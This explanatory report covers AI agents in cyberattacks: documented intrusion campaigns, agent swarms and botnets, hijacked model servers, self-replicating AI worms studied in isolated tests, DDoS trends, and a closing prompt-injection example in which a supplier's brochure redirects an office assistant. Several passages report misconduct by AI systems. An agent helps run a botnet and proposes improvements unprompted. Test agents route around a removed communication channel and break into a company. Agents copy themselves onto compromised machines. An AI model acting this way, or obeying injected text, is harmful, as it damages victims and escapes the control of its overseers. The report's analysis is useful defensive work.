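In the cases that Anthropic describes, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. The Russian espionage group chose each target itself, even though its agents handled tasks that used to need specialists. For instance, when a security product detected the group's malicious software, agents rebuilt the software until it escaped detection. The group's human operators mostly stepped in to improve the workflows.

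CARLIY0S went further towards letting models choose. Four roles based on Claude models assessed possible attacks and debated targets, then one of them, acting as arbiter, returned a decision. The operators had set up the system to attack Latin American financial institutions, so the models saved them some thought but chose only within a list or category that people had defined.

The BOSSAI operator seems to have delegated too much. The agents had instructions not to bother the operator, and they passed over potentially lucrative targets, including a Honduran military base, that they judged to be outside the scope of the job. They also produced more information than one person could handle, and some of it was wrong. An operator who asked for fewer reports and had the agents seek approval more often might have attacked fewer organisations but gained more from them.

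Greater autonomy did not reliably mean greater harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found. The damage from a break-in depends largely on what the victim has to lose and what the attacker does with the access. Autonomy mainly reduces the effort each attempt takes, so attackers can try organisations that were not previously worth attacking. It therefore raises the risk more for a small company that relied on being an unrewarding target than for a ministry that skilled spies were already attacking.

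### Uneven success

Success rates vary widely. The hacktivist broke into a third of 42 targets, and GTG-1002 broke into a handful of about 30. In the DeepSeek campaign that Unit 42 investigated, the confirmed success rate was below 1%.

These rates are not really comparable, because a "target" may be an organisation that an agent scanned once or one that it attacked for days. An attacker who puts little into each attempt may find a low rate acceptable. The number of confirmed break-ins is a better measure of harm than the number of targets, but companies tend to put the number of targets in their headlines.

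Even the number of victims can overstate what agents contributed. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The supplier held all their data in one place, so a person working by hand could have reached the same 200. The agents probably made the attack faster. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the same loose group went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

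Safeguards accounted for some of the failures. Commercial models helped the BOSSAI operator build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses, and several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese models also refused. The operator had to use modified models that ran locally, which were less effective and had too little computing power. Acronis still confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, and the theft of medical and personal data, so the weaker models were good enough to breach some organisations.

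Other targets withstood the attacks. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

The attackers mostly relied on familiar techniques: they used stolen passwords, sent deceptive emails and exploited software that nobody had updated. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in November that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic reports that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique.

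Agents also helped find new flaws. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented weakness to enter at least four websites. The group with the two undergraduates had agents examining network equipment around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about) in a single month. Some may not be real, since agents have often reported false findings, but the group did confirm several unknown flaws in a security product in its own laboratory. Defenders would recognise these methods of attack, but they could not have installed a fix for a flaw that nobody had reported.

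None of the cases includes a proper comparison between attacks with and without agents. Anthropic says that similar campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible for the hacktivist, but it is an expert judgement, not a measurement. The best evidence would compare the same operators' results before and after they adopted agents. CARLIY0S might offer this, since the group attacked banks by hand and with scripts for years, but its 4,493 stolen records are only the total it had collected by September 2026.

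The published cases are also unusual. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found, and warns that these cases are not typical misuse. Attackers who leave their own servers exposed are easier to study than careful ones, so published accounts could make agent operations look clumsier than they are.

Mandiant, which investigates intrusions of all kinds, did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. It attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. This assessment covers the year of GTG-1002 but not the 2026 cases. It is also consistent with agents being used for intrusion at scale, because an agent that tries hundreds of organisations is looking for those same failures.

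## Whether AI agents could form a botnet or spread by themselves

The BOSSAI operator attacked hundreds of organisations with a swarm of twelve agents. A botnet consists of infected devices, while the agents in a swarm may run on machines that the attacker owns, rents or has hijacked. A swarm could therefore also be a botnet, though it usually isn't. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet "with a persistent botnet" within a year. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports his prediction alongside replies from several sceptics.

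### How a botnet and a swarm differ

| Feature | Botnet | Swarm of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting members | The attacker infects another device | The attacker starts another agent on any machine that can reach a model |
| Control | Short, fixed orders through command and control | Goals in ordinary language, often through a lead agent; members may also exchange messages |
| Abilities | Whatever the program contains, such as flooding a target or relaying traffic | Working out how to attack an unfamiliar system and adjusting after errors |
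| Running costs | Almost nothing, because the devices' owners pay for electricity and connections | Computing power for every decision |
| Shutting it down | Defenders take over or block the command servers, or clean the devices | Someone cuts off the model, or the machines the agents run on |

A botnet can grow only if there are devices to infect, such as the cameras and routers that Mirai took over. The operator of a swarm of AI agents can add another agent at any time, so the swarm's size depends on how much computing power the operator can buy or steal.

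Adding a bot to a botnet lets it send a larger flood of traffic, while adding an AI agent lets the attacker pursue another target or try another approach. A thousand agents on one rented server share one connection, so they can't send a bigger flood from it than a simple script could. But they can do work that a botnet of a hundred thousand hacked cameras can't, such as reading through a stolen mailbox.

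Cutting a swarm's communications may not stop it, because agents can look for another channel, while an ordinary bot looks for orders only where its program tells it to. OpenAI's researchers once wiped a message board that some of their test agents were using, without knowing that the board existed. Within two days the agents had found another way to coordinate, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Unlike the bots in a botnet, however, all the agents in a swarm need a model, often the same one, and whoever runs that model can stop them all.

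### Three cases near the boundary

One way to sort doubtful cases is to ask what would be left if the model stopped responding.

If the agents run on rented servers, the attacker would be left with some idle rented computers. However many machines there are, this is a swarm and not a botnet, because nobody has infected them. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they carried out many thousands of actions from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", in the words of a Hugging Face statement quoted by Scientific American. A sandbox is a temporary, isolated computing environment, so even thousands of them would not be bots.

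An exposed model server is harder to classify. Many companies and hobbyists run open-weight models on their own machines with free software such as Ollama. If the owner leaves the server open to the internet without a password, anyone can send it text and receive a reply. An attacker can then run an agent's scaffold on one computer and use the model on a stranger's server. The server is not a bot unless the attacker also infects it. Until then, the attacker has installed nothing on it and can only use the service it already offers. A thousand servers used this way would resemble a botnet in that none of the owners had agreed and defenders would have to close each server separately. But a server that only returns text can't flood a website or search for victims.

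Malicious software is still ordinary malicious software if an AI model helped write or run it. The security company Trend Micro obtained 200 logs of a Russian-speaking criminal's sessions with Google's Gemini agent, covering about a month in the spring of 2026. The agent helped the criminal operate a botnet and proposed improvements 59 times unprompted. The whole command-and-control operation fitted into about five kilobytes of text, which made it easy to rebuild after a takedown. If Gemini had stopped responding, the criminal would have lost its help but presumably kept the infected devices.

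Beginners get similar help. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompts that the security team Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' computers. In one case, someone with little programming knowledge used AI to produce ordinary attack software. This could increase the number of botnets without changing how they work.

### The cost objection

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, doubts that a swarm could grow as a botnet does. A botnet's operator can hijack devices and keep them at little ongoing cost, but a swarm needs models and computing power. Attackers must either rent a commercial model, whose provider can cut them off, or pay for computers to run an open-weight one. Lee told Sabin that either way, there is a clear restraint that "we've never had on a botnet."

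In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network at a median cost of $168 per run. At that rate, 600,000 runs, one for each device in Mirai at its peak, would cost roughly $100 million. Mirai's makers would have gained little from the expense, because they didn't need an agent to break into cameras with default passwords.

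This is only an illustration, partly because prices are falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of break-ins fell at that rate, the $168 run would cost about $13 after one year and $1 after two. But Epoch's estimate comes from benchmarks, and the cost of breaking into real networks may fall at a different rate because their owners can improve them in the meantime.

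The calculation also compares unlike things, because a company's network is worth far more to a criminal than a camera. The $10,000 that the Liberian internet provider paid for Mirai attacks would cover 59 runs at $168 each, and an extortionist might consider that worthwhile if it got them into one real company. So cost would seriously hinder a swarm that needs an agent for each of a million cheap devices, but hardly one that attacks a few hundred companies. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

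Lee's leash also applies only while the agents are using a model. An attacker could use an agent to break into a machine and leave an ordinary program in control of it. The result would be a conventional botnet that uses agents to add new machines. The attacker would have to pay to acquire each device, but keeping it would cost almost nothing.

### Stolen computing power

Attackers can make somebody else pay for the model. Some use stolen API keys, as the hacktivist did, and others look for exposed model servers. Security specialists call both practices LLMjacking, after "large language model". Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that criminals were already hijacking such servers in an organised way in January 2026.

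In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the instructions of an agent that was meant to run entirely on other people's models. Its researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar published the case on 21 October. According to Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, they had set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the operators sent it the agent's full instructions. The operators expected a live model to carry these out, according to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

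The operators instructed the model to find new targets, break into websites, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. At 1.4 seconds per command, the median pace of the agents in Unit 42's campaigns, 100,000 steps would take about 39 hours of continuous work. The agent had descriptions of about 74 tools, some for controlling a botnet. The operators also included text meant to override a commercial model's safeguards.

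Symantec saw very little of this plan in action. The operators found an exposed server and sent it a task, but the honeypot did not run any of the tools, so the researchers did not see the agent scan a target, enter a system or steal anything. A day later, the model received a request from another address to decode a script for installing mining software, apparently intended for camera servers. The honeypot recorded the script but did not run it. The botnet tools show what the operators hoped to do, or perhaps only what they had copied from other software, but they are not evidence that the operators had a botnet.

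Symantec's researchers said that none of the techniques was new, but that combining them in one self-directed agent lowered the skill an attacker needs. That would be true if the agent worked, but one that got lost after 200 steps would still need a skilled person to correct it. The honeypot could not show how far this agent would have got.

Other companies have observed similar attempts. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* reports that between March and May 2026, three separate operators used Zenity's decoy servers as the AI model for their attack tools. Two of the tools were autonomous penetration-testing frameworks. On 12 June, Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool.

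Only a minority of those who find exposed model servers seem to use them so far. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses over four weeks, starting in late October. Only about 6 percent of the addresses asked a model to generate anything. About three quarters of the requests just checked what was on the server, for instance by asking for a list of models. About 33 addresses tried to override safeguards, and Lenhard describes one of these as clearly intended for cyberattacks. Fourteen decoys are a small sample, and attackers who recognised them may have moved on. But most visitors were evidently cataloguing servers that they or their customers might use later.

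Theft weakens Lee's objection but does not remove it. It shifts the bill to the victim, hides the attacker's identity and spares the attacker an account ban. But a stolen server has limited capacity and runs whatever model its owner chose. Owners of model servers also have more reason than owners of cameras to notice an intruder, because heavy use slows their own work or appears on an invoice.

### A worm that AI helped to write

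A swarm grows when its operator starts more agents, whereas a worm copies itself. An AI model may help people write a worm but play no part in its spread, or the worm itself may use a model to decide how to attack each machine it reaches.

Researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help write WeWorm, a worm that spreads through calls on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. They built it as a demonstration with three phones. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes how the team called an iPhone from an Android phone and took over the iPhone's WeChat account while the phone was still ringing. The hijacked iPhone then called another Android phone and took over the account there. Nobody had to answer either call. The caller had to be on the victim's friend list, but a worm that moves from friend to friend meets this condition automatically. Calif estimates that a real attacker could have reached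 more than a billion phones or accounts.

Calif's AI discovered the flaw in July 2026. The company says its team, working with AI, wrote the first attack in about two days and the worm in one more week. According to its own timeline, the engineers learned of the flaw on 23 July and finished the first attack on 30 July, but they had no working WeChat accounts for about four of those days. Calif says AI could do most of the work, while people decided what to target and how to test it safely. Its experienced team estimates that a worm like this used to take a larger team months, but nobody timed the same job without AI.

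Calif also argues that AI is making such attacks possible for less skilled people. WeWorm is poor evidence for this, because the people who built it find flaws for a living. They knew that calls in messaging apps were worth examining, and a beginner may lack that judgement.

Nothing in Calif's description suggests that the worm, WeWorm, itself used an AI model. It relied on one flaw, and it failed everywhere once Tencent, which owns WeChat, blocked the attack at its servers. Calif confirmed this on 28 August, 35 days after reporting the flaw. Tencent has no reason to believe that the flaw affected any users, according to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*, though Calif would not say whether the underlying flaw has been fixed.

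### A worm that carries a model

Conventional worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, contain a fixed set of attacks. They stop spreading once enough owners have patched the flaws those attacks use. A worm that could use an AI model might find other flaws to exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such a worm and tested it on a network cut off from the internet.

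Their worm is an AI agent that copies itself. It uses an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it runs a copy of the model there. On weaker machines it uses a model running elsewhere in the network, so it never needs a commercial provider.

The test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines standing in for servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. The researchers gave each machine at least one common weakness, such as outdated software or an insecure setting. In each of 15 runs, they released one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days.

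On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator-level access to 23.1 machines (70 percent of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62 percent). Guan and colleagues give the first percentage as 73.8, but that matches the 23.1 machines as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses. The copies made further copies, for 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only in 2026, after the model's training had ended. An owner who waits months to install a fix would be in more danger from a worm like this than from one limited to attacks chosen in advance.

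The conditions favoured the worm because every machine had a way in and none ran defensive software. A real company has well-protected machines as well as weak ones, and may have someone watching for intrusions. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well the agent reasons and adapts, not whether it can find scarce targets or escape notice. They also supplied the computing power for the first attacks, to represent machines that the worm had captured earlier. The experiment therefore shows that the worm could keep spreading once it had computing power, but not that it could start without any.

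The worm also spread slowly. It reached twenty machines in a week, or about three a day, which is far below Mirai's pace. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* judges that a company would probably have detected it easily, because it moved slowly and had no mature ways of hiding. However, the researchers left these out deliberately, and a criminal would include them.

Guan and colleagues say that stolen computing power reduces the attacker's cost for each new infection to zero. That would answer Lee's objection only where the worm keeps finding machines with powerful processors. Research centres and cloud companies have plenty of these machines, but homes with cameras and routers have few, so a worm there would have to send its requests to a model somewhere else. Defenders could look for those requests and block them.

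Outsiders can't easily check the results because Guan and colleagues have withheld the worm's code and parts of its design to avoid helping criminals. To replicate the results, another team would need either that code, which the researchers' university is arranging for vetted researchers to access, or a comparable worm built in equally strict isolation. The test network should be easier to get, because the researchers plan to release it. A replication would be more informative if it also included active defenders, ordinary traffic and many machines without a planted flaw, and if the worm started without donated computing power.

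In a separate experiment at Palisade Research, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents try to break into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up a working copy of a model and its scaffold there. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model from China, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, but it installed a Qwen model, not a copy of itself. The 81 percent rate would therefore apply only to the first step, and any further spread would depend on the Qwen copies' own success rate.

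A worm can spread with a 33 percent success rate if each copy makes several attempts. If each copy made only one, a chain of five successful copies would occur about once in 250 tries. But a copy that attacked four similar machines would leave 1.3 successors on average, and any average above one is enough for growth as long as vulnerable machines remain. Guan and colleagues saw something like this in their network, where individual attacks often failed but the worm spread because its copies made repeated attempts.

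Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* gave more weight to the size of the models as an obstacle. The largest take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. This objection is strong for the most capable models but weaker for the one Guan and colleagues used, which fits in 80 gigabytes of memory. Copying 80 gigabytes would take about 11 minutes over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second, and about nine hours from a home that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

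### Small models on cheap devices

A worm would be closer to Mirai if its model could run on the cheap devices that Mirai infected. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, studied this possibility in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, using devices such as off-brand Android television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

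That is only one part of replication. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The researchers expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, with small self-copying models possible soon afterwards.

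Critics replied that the tests were too simple and the controlling model ran on another machine, so the experiments did not show self-replication (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). They are right that nobody has shown a television box breaking into another using only the model it runs. Zhou and Freeman don't claim that small models can do this yet, so the disagreement is mostly about their forecast. Small models currently fail at performing all the steps in order, but the forecast assumes that progress on the separate steps will soon make one reliable enough to do so.

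Even if the forecast is right, such a worm would probably spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. Mirai went from 834 devices to 64,500 in 20 hours, doubling roughly every three hours. If the number doubled every three days instead, the same growth would take about 19 days, and growth from a single device to Mirai's peak of 600,000 would take about two months. Defenders would have more time to react, but no central server or provider to shut off. The worm could also work out how to use devices that its makers had never seen, which Mirai could not do because it relied on a list of passwords.

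## What agents add to denial-of-service attacks

Attackers have already taken over millions of television boxes without running a language model on any of them. KimWolf, a botnet that spread mainly through unofficial Android streaming boxes, had more than two million devices by January 2026, according to KrebsOnSecurity. It later took part in some of the largest floods on record, whose size came from the number of devices multiplied by the traffic each one sent.

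### Devices times bandwidth

The size of a flood is the number of machines taking part multiplied by the bandwidth each one uses. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimate that Aisuru had infected between one and four million devices when it sent its flood of 29.7 terabits per second. If all of them took part, the sum works out as follows:

- with 4 million devices, 29.7 terabits ÷ 4,000,000 ≈ 7 megabits per second each
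- with 1 million devices, 29.7 terabits ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 30 megabits per second each

Many home connections can upload at those speeds. If only some of the devices took part, each of those must have sent more. Another Aisuru attack, on Microsoft's cloud service in October 2025, provides a rough check. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Mitigates the Largest Cloud DDoS Attack Ever Recorded* (2025) reports 15.72 terabits per second from more than 500,000 internet addresses, an average of at most about 31 megabits per second per address.

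The same calculation for Mirai's attack on Krebs gives only 2 or 3 megabits per second per device, assuming Mirai used the 200,000 to 300,000 devices it had for much of that autumn. Aisuru's flood was nearly fifty times as large, probably because Aisuru had several times as many devices and each sent several times as much data.

A language model adds nothing to that product. A router that can upload 20 megabits per second will send 20 megabits per second whether a ten-year-old script or the best available model controls it. Some attackers get more out of their bandwidth by reflection. They send small requests to other people's servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. But the size of those replies depends on the servers, and scripts have used this method for years.

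The largest publicly reported attack so far reached 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025. The Hacker News (2026) attributes it to Aisuru and KimWolf together and says it lasted 35 seconds.

### More attacks, most of them small

Cloudflare (2026) blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, up 208 percent from 5.9 million a year earlier. These attacks target connections and the equipment that carries traffic, rather than flooding websites with page requests. About 96 percent of them ended in under ten minutes, and 98 percent stayed below 1 gigabit per second. Cloudflare considers this pattern typical of DDoS-for-hire services.

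Small attacks can still do damage. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) says that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website. Attacks above 1 terabit per second are very rare. There were 130 in the first quarter, 805 in the second and 251 in the third, when they made up about one in 72,500 attacks.

Other companies' totals look quite different. NETSCOUT's *Attacks on Demand* counts 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026, about an eighth more than in the previous six months, while Cloudflare blocked 23.2 million in the same period. Woollacott's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (2026) reports that the security company Link11 saw 42 percent fewer attacks on European organisations. Each company sees only part of the internet and decides for itself what counts as one attack, so nobody can say with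 much confidence that attacks have tripled worldwide.

The companies agree more about the most powerful attacks. NETSCOUT counted nearly fourteen times as many attacks above 1 terabit per second or 1 billion packets per second as it had a year earlier. Link11 measured record intensity even as its total fell.

### The takedown of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers that controlled four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the people who ran them. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the four had hijacked more than three million devices. Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, KimWolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000. The operators also sold other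 criminals access to the devices.

In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running KimWolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) notes that all four botnets had been competing for the same pool of vulnerable devices. This competition helps explain why such takedowns tend not to last. Seizing an operator's servers cuts the operator off from the devices but leaves the devices vulnerable, so a rival can take them over.

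A successor appeared within a week. On 25 March the Chinese research group XLab caught a variant of JackSkid that it traced to a new botnet, Dysphoria. According to XLab's *Botnet Rising Star* (2026), Dysphoria had about 200,000 devices by July, and its operators advertised attacks of up to 4 terabits per second. That would require an average of 20 megabits per second from each device, which is plausible. The *Dysphoria Botnet Special Report* (2026) from Shadowserver, a non-profit that warns network owners about infections, lists about 296,000 compromised devices in August.

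Dysphoria grew much as Mirai had, by guessing weak passwords and exploiting known flaws in neglected routers and cameras. Evooo1Bot, another new botnet, has been attacking devices since July and reuses Mirai's code for its flood attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*. Cloudflare blocked 273 petabytes of network-layer traffic over the quarter, of which 57 petabytes came in August from attacks it classes as Mirai.

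Cloudflare suggests that the March takedown may explain why attacks above 1 terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. But the 805 attacks came after the takedown, which weakens this explanation. A separate operation in April may have mattered more. Police in 21 countries targeted over 75,000 users of DDoS-for-hire services and took down 53 domains, and Cloudflare saw traffic decline from its April peak. If most of the 805 attacks were in April, either operation could have contributed to the later fall, but the quarterly total doesn't show when they occurred. Even after the fall, the third quarter had nearly twice as many of these attacks as the first.

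Attackers have plenty of devices from which to build the next botnet. On 2 November, Google and its partners dismantled a network of more than 1.3 million television boxes that came with malicious software already installed. Its operators used the boxes to commit advertising fraud and relay strangers' traffic. Experts told KrebsOnSecurity that the takedown probably also cut the network off from over 10 million other compromised devices, including karaoke machines.

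### Where an agent could help

An agent can't increase a router's bandwidth, but it could help with the work around an attack. The companies that absorb floods have little evidence of this, because they see the traffic but not the tools or conversations behind it. Cloudflare's two reports for 2026 do not mention attackers using AI, and neither do the key findings and summary of NETSCOUT's latest report. These omissions are weak evidence that attackers don't use AI, since a flood arranged with a chatbot's help looks like any other. Captured logs and seized servers are much more informative.

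The best-documented use is building and maintaining tools. Trend Micro's logs of a Russian-speaking criminal's sessions with Gemini show an agent helping to run a botnet. NETSCOUT's *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026) describes an exploit scanner, a program that looks for devices with known flaws, whose code had been improved with ChatGPT. Neither case includes a measurement of attack traffic, so neither shows that AI made an attack bigger.

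It could do so indirectly, by helping attackers infect more devices. Carlos Morales, who runs NETSCOUT's DDoS protection service, says this is already happening. In *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets* (Kerner, 2026), he says that attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses quickly, and that the result is "these bigger botnets". This is plausible because KimWolf grew so fast by exploiting a weakness that let it reach devices behind home firewalls. An agent that found another weakness like that would help a botnet's operator far more than one that wrote tidier code. But the Justice Department's account of KimWolf doesn't describe any role for AI, and Morales was speaking as his company announced that it had more than doubled the capacity it sells.

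Dysphoria's makers changed its encryption, its way of finding command servers and its relay system within about three months. XLab does not attribute this speed to an AI model, and a few competent programmers could have kept up the same pace.

Agents probably have less to offer in choosing targets, because many attackers already know whom they want to hit. Somebody who wants to silence a particular ministry doesn't have to search for a target the way an intruder may have to examine hundreds of companies to find one with a way in. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, politically motivated hackers claimed 149 attacks on 110 organisations within 72 hours, by a count that Cloudflare cites. Morales does say that AI can now do much of the work of choosing targets, and NETSCOUT describes assistants that could study a target before an attack. But NETSCOUT also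 describes the timing of attacks by a group called Keymous as "human-directed". More than 30 percent of them came at around six in the morning, universal time, as the working day was starting in North Africa and the Middle East.

Agents are in principle better suited to adjusting an attack while it is under way, but most attacks leave little time for this. At 1.4 seconds per command, the median pace in Unit 42's intrusion campaigns, an agent could have run about 25 commands during the record attack, which lasted 35 seconds. It would have more time in a longer attack, such as one Mirai attack in August that lasted 49.7 hours.

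The most specific claim of this kind is also one of the least reliable. It comes from a press release by Yewsafe, another company that sells protection, published on a Chinese news site as 中华网's *海外CDN服务商Yewsafe发布《2026年Q1全球DDoS攻击态势报告》* (2026). Yewsafe says that an AI system changed its combination of attack methods 97 times in 14 minutes without human help, but an ordinary script could do that by working through a list. The release gives the number of attacks above 1 terabit per second in the first quarter as both 947 and 347, while Cloudflare, a far larger company, blocked 130 in the same period. Yewsafe was also advertising a defence that it says fights AI with AI.

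The remaining possibility is that AI lets less skilled people launch attacks. NETSCOUT found a DDoS-for-hire site that had added a chatbot, so customers could describe the outcome they wanted without knowing any technical settings. From this and similar developments, it concludes that AI in DDoS has gone from "emerging trend to operational reality". One chatbot is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and NETSCOUT mostly describes what such an assistant can do, without linking it to any attack it measured. It also reports a 219 percent rise in mentions of malicious AI tools on criminal channels, but mentions don't show how much the tools are used.

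Even if the chatbot works as described, its customers needed little skill to launch an attack before it. NETSCOUT itself says that DDoS-for-hire sites had already automated scheduling, target research and some adjustment of attacks before chatbots arrived. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that distributors rented out parts of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and Dysphoria's packages start at tens of dollars. NETSCOUT says language models sold to criminals cost roughly $60 to $200 a month, which might be more than a customer pays for the attack itself.

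Akamai's *Apps, APIs, and DDoS 2026* (2026) argues that the threat is being "industrialized" rather than transformed by new methods, with attacks becoming faster, more precise and cheaper. Akamai gives AI a prominent place, and AI may well contribute to these changes, but a rental market for attacks would produce many of them on its own.

### Overload without an attacker

In January 2025 the website of Triplegangers, a seven-person company that sells 3D scans of people, went down in what looked like a DDoS attack. TechCrunch reported that the cause was OpenAI's crawler, a program that collects web pages. It had sent tens of thousands of requests from about 600 IP addresses while trying to copy the company's catalogue of more than 65,000 products. The outage affected customers in the same way a botnet attack would have.

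The Triplegangers case fits the definition of a DDoS attack except for the purpose. OpenAI wanted the site's pages and gained nothing from taking the site offline. But a server fails when it receives more requests than it can handle, whatever the sender's intent.

Careless automation can generate as much traffic as a typical attack. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, reported in 2024 that a faulty AI crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, nearly 10 of them in a single day. That day's traffic averaged about 900 megabits per second, and 98 percent of the attacks in Cloudflare's latest quarter stayed below a similar rate. The comparison is rough because a flood is data arriving at a site, while these downloads were data leaving it. The crawler's downloads left Read the Docs with a bandwidth bill of more than $5,000.

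Neither crawler was an AI agent, since a crawler follows links and copies pages by fixed rules. Agents that people send out to shop or do research could have a similar effect, because they read faster than people do. Suppose a small shop's website can serve 50 pages a second. If each visitor opens a page every 30 seconds, the site can handle 1,500 visitors at once. If visitors instead send agents that each open a page every 1.4 seconds, 70 agents will use all of its capacity.

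The remedy depends on who is sending the traffic. A botnet's traffic is worthless to the site, so defenders try to discard all of it, and the police can seize the operator's servers. A crawler usually belongs to an identifiable company that doesn't want to cause damage, so the site can also make requests that a botnet's operator would ignore. Triplegangers corrected its robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone, and blocked OpenAI's crawler. Read the Docs blocked the faulty crawler, wrote to the company that ran it and sought reimbursement.

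Blocking automated visitors does more harm when some of them are customers' agents. According to NETSCOUT, defenders already struggle to separate malicious traffic from legitimate demand, partly because attackers relay their traffic through ordinary home internet connections. A shop that blocked every automated visitor would deny service to real customers who had sent an agent to buy something, and would lose their business.

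Some crawlers fall between the two cases because their owners disguise them or keep sending them after a site has told them to stop. These owners want the pages rather than an outage, but they can hardly call the next outage an accident. The site may have to filter the crawler's traffic much as it would a botnet's, although it could also sue the owner if it can identify them.

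## Deployed agents as new points of attack

A shop that has to decide whether to admit its customers' agents may also run its own agent to answer email or order stock. An outsider who can influence that agent may not need to break into the shop's systems, because the shop has already given the agent access and credentials.

### What an assistant adds to the attack surface

A system's attack surface includes every point an attacker could try, even a login page with no flaws. The damage an attacker could do depends on what the system has permission to do, not on the size of the attack surface. Connecting an assistant to email, files and a browser increases the attack surface because more outsiders can reach the assistant, and it increases the potential damage because the assistant can do more.

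Suppose Priya, the office manager at a small architecture firm, asks an AI assistant to arrange a visit to a tile supplier. She has connected the assistant to her email, the firm's shared files and her browser.

| Access | What the assistant reads | Who can put text there | What it can do | Whose authority it acts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | Messages, attachments, invitations | Anyone who knows Priya's address | Reply, forward messages, book meetings | Priya's, so recipients see her name |
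| Shared files | Plans, price lists, notes | Colleagues, and clients who send documents | Copy, edit and share files | Priya's, including folders she never opens |
| Browser | The supplier's website and reviews of it | The supplier, reviewers, advertisers | Fill in forms, place orders | Priya's, on every site where she has logged in |

Without the assistant, the supplier's brochure could affect the firm only if Priya read and acted on it. But if the brochure contains a line telling AI assistants to book the longest available tour, and the assistant complies, Priya loses an afternoon. Nobody has stolen a password or exploited faulty code, and the firm's records show an ordinary booking from her account.

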